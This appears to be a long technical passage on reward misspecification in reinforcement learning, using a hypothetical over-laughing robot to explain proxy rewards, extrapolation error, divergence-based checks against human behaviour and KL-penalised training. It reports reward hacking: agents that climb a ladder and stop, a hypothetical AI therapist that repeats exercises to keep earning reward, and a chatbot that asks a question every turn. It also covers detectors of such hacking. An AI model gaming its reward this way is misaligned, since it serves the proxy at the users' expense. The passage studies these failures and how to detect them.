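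They find the same pattern in an earlier experiment with Atari games, in which agents trained on learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Their hypothetical example of an AI therapist is closer to the case of maximising engagement. The therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If it is rewarded for each short success, curing a patient ends the rewards, because the patient leaves. The policy with the highest reward may be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

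Marklund and colleagues do not discuss laughter, but their result can be applied to it by treating laughter as the means and a good conversation as the end. They expect trouble when rewarding states are hard to revisit and when the states that lead to them are easy to revisit but worth little in themselves. A good conversation takes time to develop and needs the other person's cooperation, whereas the robot can laugh at any moment. The robot's reward was also further from the true reward than the proxy in the example, since it gave credit for laughs, looks and replies but none for a good conversation itself.

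The comparison is imperfect. Sharing a laugh is often pleasant in itself, so only a laugh that the user doesn't share corresponds to a means that is unpleasant in itself. The example also rewards the agent for every step it spends at the means, whereas a reward for pace favours many short laughs over one endless laugh. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for later work.

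Marklund and colleagues mention a 1999 method by Ng and colleagues that speeds up learning by rewarding progress, without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gains a bonus for moving closer to the goal and loses it for moving away, so standing still or going round in circles earns nothing extra. The designer still has to reward the goal itself, and nobody had a direct measure of a good conversation to use as the laughing robot's reward.

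### The highest estimate and the thinnest data

In both of these problems, the agent earns its proxy reward, but an agent trained on recordings may fail to earn even that.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term "extrapolation error" for a network's unrealistic value estimates for actions that the data hardly cover. These estimates can be too low as easily as too high, but an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is overestimated.

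Suppose a listener can respond to a remark in four ways, and the agent estimates the value of each from recorded examples. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by its typical error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

| Response | Examples | True Q-value | Typical error | Estimate if too low | Estimate if too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
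| Stay quiet | 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Nod | 2,500 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Short laugh | 100 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Long laugh | 4 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

The long laugh is by far the worst response. But half the time its estimate is 12.0, higher than any other response's estimate can be, so the agent chooses it half the time. If the four errors are independent, the highest estimate averages 11.4, but the response the agent chooses is really worth 8.7 on average, less than if it stayed quiet every time.

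The highest of a set of value estimates can be too high even when each estimate is unbiased. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this can happen in a plain table of values, without any neural network. Actions with less data have larger errors in their estimates, so they are more likely to have the highest estimate by luck. Extreme behaviour is rare in recordings of people, so the agent's estimates of its value are the least reliable.

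For the laughing robot, only about 1.5 per cent of the recorded steps contained laughter. If its errors shrank as they do in the table, the error in its estimated value of laughing would be about eight times the error for not laughing. The real ratio is unknown because a network also learns from similar situations and because neighbouring steps are not independent examples.

Small errors can also build up as they pass back from one training target to the next. If taking the maximum adds just 0.01 at each step, a discount factor of 0.99 turns this into an excess of

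0.99 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.99

in every Q-value. An excess that was equal for laughing and not laughing would make no difference to what the agent does. It does harm when thin data make the value of laughing too high by more.

Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated hopping robot to test how serious the problem is. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same data by the same method, but only one had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other did worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps recorded by an expert. It soon started choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

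The expert's recordings failed because they contained few mistakes and therefore little evidence that mistakes are bad. Recordings of people talking have the same gap, since nobody in them puts the other person off by laughing for three minutes. The hopping robot is a harder case in one respect, because it chooses from a continuous range of movements, most of which no recording could cover. The laughing robot had only two actions, and the data contained examples of both.

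*SMAC* (2026) lists the usual remedies: train the policy to stay close to the recorded actions, limit the actions that can enter the training targets, or lower the values of unfamiliar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues use a separate network to propose actions like those in the recordings, and the agent chooses mainly among these. They prove that, in small problems where actions have fixed results, a method of this kind does at least as well as the recorded behaviour. In the table, excluding any response with fewer than 50 examples would remove the long laugh and raise the average true value of the chosen response from 8.7 to 10.3.

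Penalising all unfamiliar actions can discourage good ones, so *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate the beneficial ones from the harmful ones. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in simulated walking tasks that too strong a correction can also make the estimates too low.

More data or a live trial would correct the estimated value of the long laugh, but not a reward that leaves out comfort. Running the robot with real users can therefore show which problem it has. If the pace is much lower than its Q-values predicted, the estimates were wrong, whereas the reward was wrong if the pace is as high as predicted and the users are miserable.

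### What can remove the extreme

The simplest remedy is to limit what the agent can do, for example by making a robot stop laughing after nine seconds so that it cannot laugh for 198. But an agent maximising a flawed proxy will tend to go right up to its limit, so the choice of limit largely determines the behaviour. In the example of pace and comfort, a limit of 10 per cent laughter gives the best possible conversation, while a limit of 50 per cent gives one worse than the actors'. The limit also has to be on the right quantity, because a robot with a nine-second limit on each laugh could still start a new one every ten seconds.

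Diminishing returns do little on their own to prevent extreme behaviour. In the example, going from no laughter to 10 per cent adds 3.2 to pace, while going from 50 to 100 per cent adds only 2.9. The robot still ends up laughing all the time, because each extra laugh increases the reward and reduces nothing that the proxy counts. If the reward levelled off at a pace of 3.2, the robot would gain nothing by laughing more than 10 per cent of the time, but it would have no reason to avoid it either. Diminishing returns work properly only when the reward also counts comfort, because a loss of comfort can then outweigh a small gain in pace.

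A better proxy would include everything people care about, with the right weight on each part. If the robot's reward were pace plus comfort, with equal weights, the robot would laugh half the time. The real value would be 28.3, compared with 31.0 for the actors, even though the reward includes both attributes.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, some proxy rewards every attribute and still drives an optimiser to that state, however little people like it. In their example, a restaurant agent is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They stress that the theorem does not show that designers are likely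 to choose such a proxy. In the laughing example, a designer with roughly the right weights would get roughly the right behaviour.

A designer can also set a minimum for some attributes instead of weighing them against the others. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) develops a related approach in which each of several proxies has a threshold for acceptable performance. If the robot had to keep comfort at 9 or above and could otherwise maximise pace, it would laugh 19 per cent of the time, for a real value of 31.4, slightly better than the actors. But the designer needs a way to measure comfort, and Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss what nobody can measure.

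Stopping early avoids some of that difficulty. In the example, any amount of laughter between 1.5 and 25 per cent is better than the actors' amount, so a robot that pursued pace only moderately would improve the conversation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Even when a designer can convey very little about what people want, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof doesn't show whether a given designer's proxy is suitable, or how much to optimise it.

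Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a rule for when to stop or change the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of having slightly more of it, divided by how much of the shared limit that increase would use up. At the actors' level of laughter, the sensitivity is 0.41 for pace and 0.15 for comfort, so rewarding pace makes sense. At 10 per cent laughter both are 0.16, so trading one for the other gains nothing more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivity improves the outcome as long as the agent wastes no resources and does not move too far between updates.

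Neth replies that anyone who could measure sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the looser rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving or worsening, but it can still fail if the harm has several possible causes or appears late. For example, a user might put up with a laughing robot for a week before switching it off.

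Recordings of people offer another way to choose a stopping point, without a measure of comfort. The designer can stop the agent, or at least look more closely, once its behaviour has moved a certain distance from the recorded behaviour. In the example, the designer would have to do this before laughter reached 25 per cent, and would need to quantify how far 25 per cent is from 1.5 per cent.

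## How a divergence compares an agent with people

The gap between laughing 1.5 per cent of the time and laughing 25 per cent of the time is easy to state, because each is a single number. Laugh lengths are harder to compare, since people and agents each produce a whole range of them. A divergence turns the difference between two such ranges into one number. The full check has six steps:

1. Choose a statistic of behaviour, such as the length of each laugh.
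2. Measure it in the agent's behaviour and in the reference data (the recordings of people).
3. Sort both sets of measurements into the same bins and work out the share in each bin.
4. Add a small amount to the bins so that none is empty, which is called smoothing.
5. Calculate the divergence between the two sets of shares.
6. Calculate it again between one half of the human recordings and the other half.

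The last step is needed because two groups of people never behave identically. The designer can learn little from the agent's score without knowing the score when one group of people is compared with another.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) used a similar procedure in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* to judge software that simulates drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They chose nine statistics, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. Entrants supplied 32 simulations of each eight-second street scene. Montali and colleagues made histograms of the statistics in these simulations, added 0.1 of an observation to each bin, and calculated how probable the real road users' behaviour was under the histograms. Scores ran from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Simulated road users that kept their speed and heading scored 0.287, and the best entrant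 scored 0.645. But an entry that replayed the real recordings scored only 0.722, partly because the score pools all the moments of a scene, and a real car's speed changes from moment to moment. The best entrant was therefore much closer to real traffic than 0.645 out of 1 suggests.

### One histogram, several measures

Suppose people's laughs and an agent's laughs have these lengths:

| Length of laugh | People | Agent |
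|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 60% | 60% |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 25% | 15% |
| 2 to 3 seconds | 10% | 5% |
| 3 to 4 seconds | 5% | 20% |

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. It has two versions, because the average can run over people's laughs or over the agent's. Write h for people's share of a bin and a for the agent's share. Then

KL(people, agent) = sum of h × ln(h ÷ a)

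= 0.25 × ln(25/15) + 0.10 × ln(10/5) + 0.05 × ln(5/20) = 0.128

KL(agent, people) = sum of a × ln(a ÷ h)

= 0.15 × ln(15/25) + 0.05 × ln(5/10) + 0.20 × ln(20/5) = 0.166

Laughs of under a second contribute nothing, because the shares are equal and ln 1 is zero.

These numbers measure how quickly someone could tell the agent from a person. Suppose a listener knows both histograms and hears a series of unrelated laughs, all from either the agent or one person. If the agent is the source, each laugh adds 0.166 on average to the logarithm of the odds that it is the agent, so the odds reach 100 to 1 after about 28 laughs. If a person is the source, the listener needs about 36 laughs to be equally confident of that.

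Symmetric KL adds the two versions, which gives 0.294 here. Some authors halve the sum, which gives 0.147.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both histograms with a half-and-half mixture of the two. The mixture here has shares of 60, 20, 7.5 and 12.5 per cent, and

JS = ½ × KL(people, mixture) + ½ × KL(agent, mixture) = ½ × 0.039 + ½ × 0.031 = 0.035

The mixture has a nonzero probability in every bin that either side uses, so this formula never divides by zero. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches when the two sides share no bins.

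The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein distance compare running totals. Among people, 60 per cent of laughs last under one second, 85 per cent under two and 95 per cent under three. For the agent, the totals are 60, 75 and 80 per cent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two sets of totals, which is 0.15.

The Wasserstein distance is the average change needed to turn one histogram into the other. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, define it using the matching between the two sets of measurements that gives the smallest average change. To match people in the example, the agent would have to shorten 10 per cent of its laughs by two seconds and another 5 per cent by one second. The average change over all laughs is 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 seconds. Adding up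 the gaps between the two histograms' running totals and multiplying by the bin width gives the same answer.

Of these measures, only the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the agent's values are from people's. Suppose the agent's longest 20 per cent of laughs last five seconds instead of three to four. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic rises to 0.20, and it would still be 0.20 if those laughs lasted 198 seconds. The KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences compare bins one at a time, so they don't depend on how far apart the bins are either. The Wasserstein distance is about 0.55 seconds when those laughs last five seconds, and it rises to about 39 seconds when they last 198.

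Bins and smoothing also affect the score. Merging the two longest bins in the example cuts KL(people, agent) from 0.128 to 0.051, because people and the agent differ less in how many laughs last over two seconds than in how many last over three. Wider bins can only hide differences. If the top bin is "five seconds or more", a six-second laugh and a 198-second laugh count the same.

The effect of smoothing depends on how much the designer adds to each bin, and no amount is obviously right. Suppose people and the agent each produce 100 laughs, and one of the agent's laughs falls in a fifth bin where people have none. Without smoothing, KL(agent, people) is infinite. That bin contributes 0.069 to the score if the designer adds a thousandth of a laugh to every bin, 0.026 with a tenth of a laugh, and 0.013 with a whole laugh.

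Leaving the score infinite would be worse, because a bin may be empty only for lack of recordings. The actors in the laughter studies produced roughly 1,200 laughs, none longer than 9.17 seconds. If those laughs were independent, there would be a reasonable chance of recording none longer than that even if as many as one human laugh in 400 were, so this evidence doesn't justify an infinite score for a robot that laughs for 9.5 seconds.

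### The scores of the laughing robot

Hussain and colleagues used symmetric KL to compare the lengths of the agents' laughs with the actors'. They obtained 0.2890 for NFQ and 0.1921 for batch-DQN. They don't report the bin width, the smoothing, or whether they added or averaged the KL divergences in the two directions. If they treated both agents alike, batch-DQN's lower score supports their conclusion that it laughs more like a person. Without those details, though, readers can't meaningfully compare the scores with another study's.

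NFQ's longest laugh, at 198 seconds, accounts for almost none of its 0.2890 score, even though both the laugh and the score are higher than the other agent's. The calculation below is not in the study, but it needs only the published mean, maximum and standard deviation.

If the table pools all the laughs, its standard deviation implies that no more than about one NFQ laugh in 3,800 was that long. The longest laugh is 197.3 seconds above the mean, so the exact limit is

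3.18² ÷ (3.18² + 197.3²) = 1 ÷ 3,850

A bin in which the agent has a share a and people have a share h adds

(a − h) × ln(a ÷ h)

to symmetric KL. Here a is at most 1/3,850, or 0.00026. The actors never laughed for that long, so h is whatever the smoothing puts there.

| People's share of the bin after smoothing | Most that the 198-second laugh can add |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0008 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0014 |
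| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0038 |

The largest of these contributions is only 1.3 per cent of NFQ's score. If the robot had laughed for one second instead of 198 on that occasion, its score would have been about 0.285 instead of 0.289. If Hussain and colleagues averaged the two versions of KL, the contributions are half as large.

Batch-DQN's 46-second laugh might have added more to its score than NFQ's much longer laugh added to NFQ's. The same formula allows one such laugh in every 2,131. With a smoothed share of one in a million, this could add 0.0029, twice the limit for NFQ's laugh. The difference between the two agents' scores must therefore come mostly from laughs that occurred more often. NFQ may have produced many laughs of ten or twenty seconds, or the wrong mixture of half-second and one-second ones, but the published figures don't show which.

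The problem is immediately visible in the maximum. Hussain and colleagues printed the maximum and the divergence in the same table, and singled out the maximum as the prominent weakness of NFQ.

Comparing percentiles, a common way to examine the tail (the longest laughs), would probably have missed the overlong laugh. In *Data-Space Validation of High-Dimensional Models by Comparing Sample Quantiles*, Thorp, Peiris and colleagues (2024) compare simulated galaxies with real ones by plotting the percentiles of one set against those of the other. Such a plot gives more visual weight to the tails than a plot of running totals. They stop at whole percentiles because finer ones are noisy. Whole percentiles work well when several per cent of an agent's laughs are too long, but a laugh that occurs once in 3,850 times lies beyond even the 99.9th percentile.

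A single labelling error can produce the maximum, which also tends to grow with the length of the recording, so a fair comparison needs similar numbers of laughs from people and the agent. Counting the agent's laughs that exceed the longest human laugh is more stable because it gives a rate. Neither statistic can replace the divergence, since a robot that never laughs would pass both. Montali and colleagues make the same point about simulated traffic, where cars that never move can reduce the collision rate to zero.

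The Wasserstein distance can also be made more sensitive to extremes. The ordinary version averages the mismatches over all laughs, so one 198-second laugh in 3,850 would add only about 0.05 seconds. Under Ramdas and colleagues' definition, the designer can raise each mismatch to a power before averaging, then take the corresponding root. With squares, that one laugh would bring the distance to at least 3 seconds, three times the length of an average human laugh. As the power increases, the result approaches the largest single mismatch, which is at least 189 seconds.

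### One per cent of alien behaviour

The same problem arises with any behaviour that is rare in the agent and absent in people. For example, 99 per cent of an agent's laughs might match the human distribution of lengths exactly, while the other 1 per cent last 198 seconds.

| Measure | Score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| KL(people, agent) | 0.010 | no limit |
| KL(agent, people), without smoothing | infinite | no limit |
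| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.69 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.01 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | about 2 seconds | no limit |

KL(people, agent) is small because it averages over what people do. People never laugh for 198 seconds, so those laughs affect the score only by leaving slightly less room for ordinary ones. Each ordinary bin has 99 per cent of the human share, and ln(1 ÷ 0.99) is 0.010. The result would be the same if the agent screamed 1 per cent of the time instead. If a designer accepts any agent with a KL(people, agent) of up to D, the agent can spend as much as

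1 − e^(−D)

of its behaviour on things no person does. For a limit of 0.1, that is 9.5 per cent.

KL(agent, people) averages over what the agent does. The score is infinite because a listener who heard a single 198-second laugh would know at once that it wasn't a person. Smoothing makes the score finite, but the result depends heavily on how much smoothing is used. It is about 0.08 if the designer gives the empty bin a share of one in a million, and 0.17 if the share is one in ten billion.

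An agent can also fail by leaving out things that people do. If all its laughs lasted under a second, KL(people, agent) would be infinite in the four-bin example, because people sometimes laugh for longer, but KL(agent, people) would be only ln(1 ÷ 0.60) = 0.51. KL(people, agent) is therefore more useful to a designer who wants variety, and KL(agent, people) to one who is worried about unnatural extremes. Montali and colleagues' score rewards variety because it measures how probable the simulations make real behaviour, which in the long run amounts to KL(people, agent) plus a constant. They found that 32 varied simulations per scene scored 11 per cent better than 32 identical ones from the same model.

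Traffic simulation also shows that the rate of a rare event can improve while an overall score gets worse. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, report both measures for several simulators and describe them as complementary. In one comparison, they used safe-driving rules to steer an existing simulator's choices. Collisions fell from 4.7 to 4.2 per cent, but the realism score also fell slightly, from 0.7647 to 0.7611, so choosing by realism alone would have favoured the version with more collisions.

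Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether divergences can detect reward hacking. They trained sets of policies on flawed proxy rewards and labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to the real aim. They then compared each one with a trusted policy, a smaller network that behaved acceptably. At regular intervals in a simulation, they calculated the divergence between the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation.

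In one task, a policy set the level of social distancing in a simulated epidemic, and its proxy reward left out the political cost. Pairing each of the six problematic policies with each of the seven acceptable ones gives 42 pairs. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the trusted policy was higher for the problematic policy in only 19 pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Pan and colleagues also tried the Hellinger distance, a related measure based on square roots of probabilities. Its average was higher for the problematic policy in 25 pairs, but its range (the largest value in a simulation minus the smallest) was higher in 37. A plausible explanation is that the problematic policies behaved normally most of the time and departed sharply from the trusted policy at a few moments.

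However, the average did better than the range in three of the four traffic tasks. In one of these, the average Hellinger distance ranked 75 per cent of pairs correctly and the range 57 per cent. No detector worked well on every task. Each task had 10 to 23 policies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results are a good reason to report both an average and an extreme.

### How often, when and with whom

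A histogram of laugh lengths does not show how often the agent laughs. A robot could copy its laugh lengths from the actors' recordings and pause for one second after each laugh. It would laugh about half the time, but its divergence from people in laugh length would be close to zero.

The agents in Hussain and colleagues' second study laughed even more than that. The remedy is to compare the share of time spent laughing, which needs only two bins, laughing and not laughing. If an agent laughs 50 per cent of the time and the actors laugh 1.5 per cent of the time, the symmetric KL is 2.03, seven times NFQ's score for laugh length. However, a designer could notice so large a difference without calculating a divergence.

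The published figures from the first study also imply a difference in frequency, which the divergence of 0.2890 does not include. At least 3,850 laughs averaging 1.15 seconds add up to 74 minutes of laughter. The recordings last about 21 hours, counting each dialogue twice. If NFQ played through them once, it laughed at least 6 per cent of the time, four times as much as the actors.

Timing is also missing, and comparing the total amount of laughter doesn't supply it. If someone moved the actors' own laughs to random moments, both scores would still be zero. To detect the change, the designer has to compare laugh lengths within each kind of context. Suppose half of all laughs follow jokes and half follow bad news:

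| | People: long laughs | Agent: long laughs |
|---|---|---|
| After jokes | 40% | 10% |
| After bad news | 10% | 40% |
| All laughs together | 25% | 25% |

The pooled score is zero. KL(people, agent) is 0.31 after jokes and 0.23 after bad news, for an average of 0.27. This is an instance of a general rule:

KL for context and length together = KL for context + average KL for length within each context

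Neither term on the right can be negative, so describing behaviour in more detail can raise the true divergence but never lower it. A low score on a crude statistic therefore doesn't rule out a large difference on a finer one.

Montali and colleagues compared behaviour within each street scene for a similar reason. Other researchers had pooled speeds and changes of acceleration over a whole collection of scenes and calculated Wasserstein distances, but Montali and colleagues found that this kind of measure was not very sensitive in their experiments.

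Dividing behaviour by context works only if the recordings contain what people were reacting to. Wang and colleagues describe a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors can't detect. The recording shows a car stopping for no apparent reason, and a simulator trained on it learns to stop for no reason. A laugh at someone's raised eyebrow would seem just as unprompted in a sound recording. If the check uses only sound, an agent that laughs at nothing may match the actors very well.

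More detail also requires more data. The laughing robot's situation consists of 209 numbers, and dividing each into just "high" and "low" would give 2²⁰⁹ combinations, far more than any recording could fill, so nobody can estimate the occupancy measure (the share of time spent in each combination of situation and action) by counting. The Wasserstein distance needs no bins, but Ramdas and colleagues note that its error shrinks slowly in many dimensions. With n measurements in d dimensions, for d of three or more, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data.

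To reduce the number of dimensions, Thorp and colleagues compare only the few combinations of measurements that vary most in the reference data. They warn that this can miss a difference in a combination they left out. That would be a serious weakness for finding unnatural behaviour, which may well vary in ways that human behaviour doesn't. As a safeguard, they suggest checking whether the chosen combinations explain as much of the variation in the test data as in the reference data.

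Pan and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty because their reference was another policy, so they could compute its action probabilities in any situation the agent reached. A recording of a person contains only one action for each recorded situation, and none for any other situation.

Pooling can also hide differences between users. Suppose people laugh for about one second nine times out of ten and for five seconds the tenth time, whoever they are talking to. An agent that always laughed for one second with nine users and always for five seconds with a tenth would produce the same pooled histogram if it laughed equally often with each, but the tenth user would have a very strange conversation. Calculating a score for each user and reporting the worst would reveal this.

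Each user provides few laughs, which makes the comparison difficult. At the actors' rate of about one laugh every 63 seconds, 100 laughs would take an hour and three quarters of conversation.

### How much of the score is chance

Small samples make a divergence too high. Even if an agent's true behaviour were identical to people's, the laughs that happened to occur in a test would not fill the bins in exactly the human proportions, and a divergence counts every mismatch as a positive amount. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) gives the size of the effect for a large sample of n independent observations in k bins. When the true shares are known, the KL divergence of the sample from the truth averages about

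(k − 1) ÷ 2n

With 20 bins and 100 laughs, a perfect agent would score 19 ÷ 200 = 0.095 on average, so it would still appear to differ from people. With 1,000 laughs, the average falls to 0.0095. The score also varies by about 0.03 from one sample of 100 laughs to the next. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) estimates a nearly identical spread for KL in the opposite direction, when the true shares are equal and one observation is added to each bin for smoothing.

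In practice the human shares come from a sample too, and the two errors add up. For the laughter scores, assume half-second bins, of which human laughs could fill at most 19. With about 1,200 human laughs and 3,850 from NFQ, chance would add roughly

(19 − 1) × (1/1,200 + 1/3,850) = 0.02

to the sum of the two KL versions. This is a rough figure, because the formula is unreliable for nearly empty bins and one actor's laughs are not independent of each other. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain scores of 0.19 and 0.29.

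A designer can also measure the effect of chance by pooling all the laughs, dealing them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculating the divergence between the groups. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise when there is no real difference, so the designer can set a threshold that chance exceeds only, say, one time in twenty. Ramdas and colleagues describe the general logic of such tests. Thorp and colleagues warn that with very large samples, a test will detect differences too small to matter, so even when a score passes the threshold, the designer still has to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

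Comparing people with people is more useful because it includes real differences between individuals as well as chance. Williams (2007) did this in *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations*, which evaluates programs that imitate telephone callers. The real callers used an automated service that connected them to colleagues. Williams gave each call 20 points for reaching the right person, minus a deduction for each turn the system took, and compared the distributions of scores. He used a Cramér-von Mises divergence, which is based on the average squared gap between the distributions' running totals, and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. He chose it over KL because KL requires estimating the probability of each score, which is unreliable with only 50 or 100 calls.

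One group of real callers differed from another by 0.098. The most careful simulation, which copied both the callers' habits and the speech recogniser's errors, scored 0.067, so it was at least as close to the test callers as other real callers were. The crudest simulation, with perfectly cooperative callers and no recognition errors, scored 0.36. Williams also calculated that, with 100 real calls and 1,000 simulated ones, two simulations' scores must differ by 0.09 to rank them with 95 per cent confidence. The gap between 0.067 and 0.36 is well above that, but two other simulations scored 0.20 and 0.21, which are too close to rank with that confidence.

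Hussain and colleagues don't report comparing one group of actors with another. Splitting the 1,200 human laughs randomly in half would give a symmetric KL of about 0.06 by chance, under the same rough assumptions as before. Splitting the actors into two groups of five would probably give a higher score, because some people laugh longer than others. If that score were 0.15, batch-DQN's 0.1921 would be close to ordinary human variation, but if it were 0.07, batch-DQN would be clearly unlike the actors. Without that score, 0.1921 shows only that batch-DQN is closer to people than NFQ is.

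### Which people to compare with

Extra statistics cannot correct for unsuitable reference data. How long the ten actors laughed depended partly on the scenes they were performing. A robot tutor with a divergence of zero from these recordings would laugh like an actor in an emotional scene, which may be quite wrong for a lesson on fractions. Recordings of good human tutors would be a better reference, but few collections are as large or as carefully labelled as the recordings of the actors.

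The designer also has to decide whether the agent should match people's worst behaviour. Montali and colleagues wanted simulated traffic to include careless drivers, because a driverless car will meet them on real roads. They noted that entrants who eliminated collisions from their simulations were arguably removing part of real human behaviour. The designer of a robot listener has no such reason to reproduce the rudest or most tiresome people in the reference data. It makes sense to penalise the robot for laughing longer than people do and to accept a shortage of the longest human laughs, which is a reason to use KL(agent, people) with a separate limit on maximum length.

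## Training with a penalty for departing from human behaviour

A designer can also use a divergence during training, instead of waiting to test the finished agent. The agent then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(agent, reference)

The reference is a policy that behaves roughly as people do, such as a network trained to imitate recordings. The weight β (beta) sets how much extra reward a given departure from the reference must bring to outweigh the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this penalised reward as the typical objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward function to people's choices between answers and then train a language model to maximise it. Without the penalty, the model may exploit errors in the reward function.

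KL in this direction penalises the agent heavily for behaviour that is very rare in the reference, and much less for leaving out things that people do.

### How the weight sets the behaviour

The best policy has a simple formula when the agent makes a single choice. Write r for the reward of an action, h for its probability under the reference and a for its probability under the agent's policy. The agent maximises

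sum of a × r − β × sum of a × ln(a ÷ h)

Making an action slightly more likely changes this total at the rate r − β × ln(a ÷ h) − β. At the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So r − β × ln(a ÷ h) is a constant, which gives

a = h × e^(r ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the same formula for a language model's replies.

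Suppose a robot can laugh or stay quiet. The reference laughs 1.5 per cent of the time, as the actors did, and the proxy reward is 1 for laughing and 0 for staying quiet. The formula multiplies the reference's odds of laughing by e^(1 ÷ β).

| Weight β | Odds of laughing multiplied by | Time spent laughing | KL(agent, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 45% | 1.23 |

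In the earlier example of pace and comfort, the conversation was best when the robot laughed 10 per cent of the time, and would be worse than the actors' at 45 per cent. Halving the penalty's weight moves the robot from 10 to 45 per cent, and the designer cannot tell from the formula which weight is right. The designer could instead cap the KL. The conversation stops being better than the actors' at about 25 per cent laughter, which is a KL of 0.50 from the reference, so a cap below 0.50 would have been safe. But the designer could work that out only by knowing how laughter affects comfort.

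The penalty also gives little protection against large errors in the estimated reward. If the robot's network put the reward for laughing at 10 instead of 1, a weight of 0.5 would multiply the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the robot would laugh almost all the time. Only an action with a probability of exactly zero under the reference is safe from this, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A language model rules out no sentence in this way, because it gives every possible sentence some probability, however small.

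When an agent makes many choices, the penalty applies to each one. For a language model, the penalty for each word is β times the difference between the logarithms of the word's probability under the agent and under the reference. The reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

### Chatbots that learned from people's reactions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used a KL penalty on a problem much like the laughing robot's. They trained chatbots offline to draw laughter and other positive reactions from users. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with about three times as much data.

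For the 2020 study, the team first trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, put them online, and recorded what users wrote back. After removing profanities and unusable messages, they had 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. The new agents learned from these recordings alone. Each action was the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the reference policy was a language model trained on people's written conversations.

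Users could vote replies up or down, but few did so often enough to provide a good training signal. So Jaques and colleagues calculated 30 other possible rewards and checked which were higher for upvoted replies. Conversation length was not higher for these replies, although it is a common sign of engagement and had been part of the reward in 2019. They kept eight rewards, including the positive feeling in the user's next message, how often the user typed something like "ha" or "lol", and how closely the reply resembled what the user had said. The chatbot could also earn rewards through its own wording, with 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark.

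With plain Q-learning, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and made every sentence the maximum length of 30 words or word fragments. Much of its output was English that nobody would use, such as "where did you say to me?" The constant questions seem to exploit the reward, while the garbled phrases look more like extrapolation error, meaning unreliable value estimates caused by too little data. A penalty for departing from the language model reduces both problems, and the experiment does not separate its effects on each.

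For the penalised chatbots, Jaques and colleagues divided the reward by 2 and subtracted the KL, which is equivalent to a β of 2. These chatbots wrote plausible sentences and became noticeably more cheerful and polite. In the 2020 study, 80 people talked to the chatbots for at least six turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total runs from 5 to 35. The last column below combines users' positive reactions to each chatbot on a standardised scale where zero is average.

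| Chatbot | Total rating | Diversity | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no reward training | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Soft Q-learning with KL penalty | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
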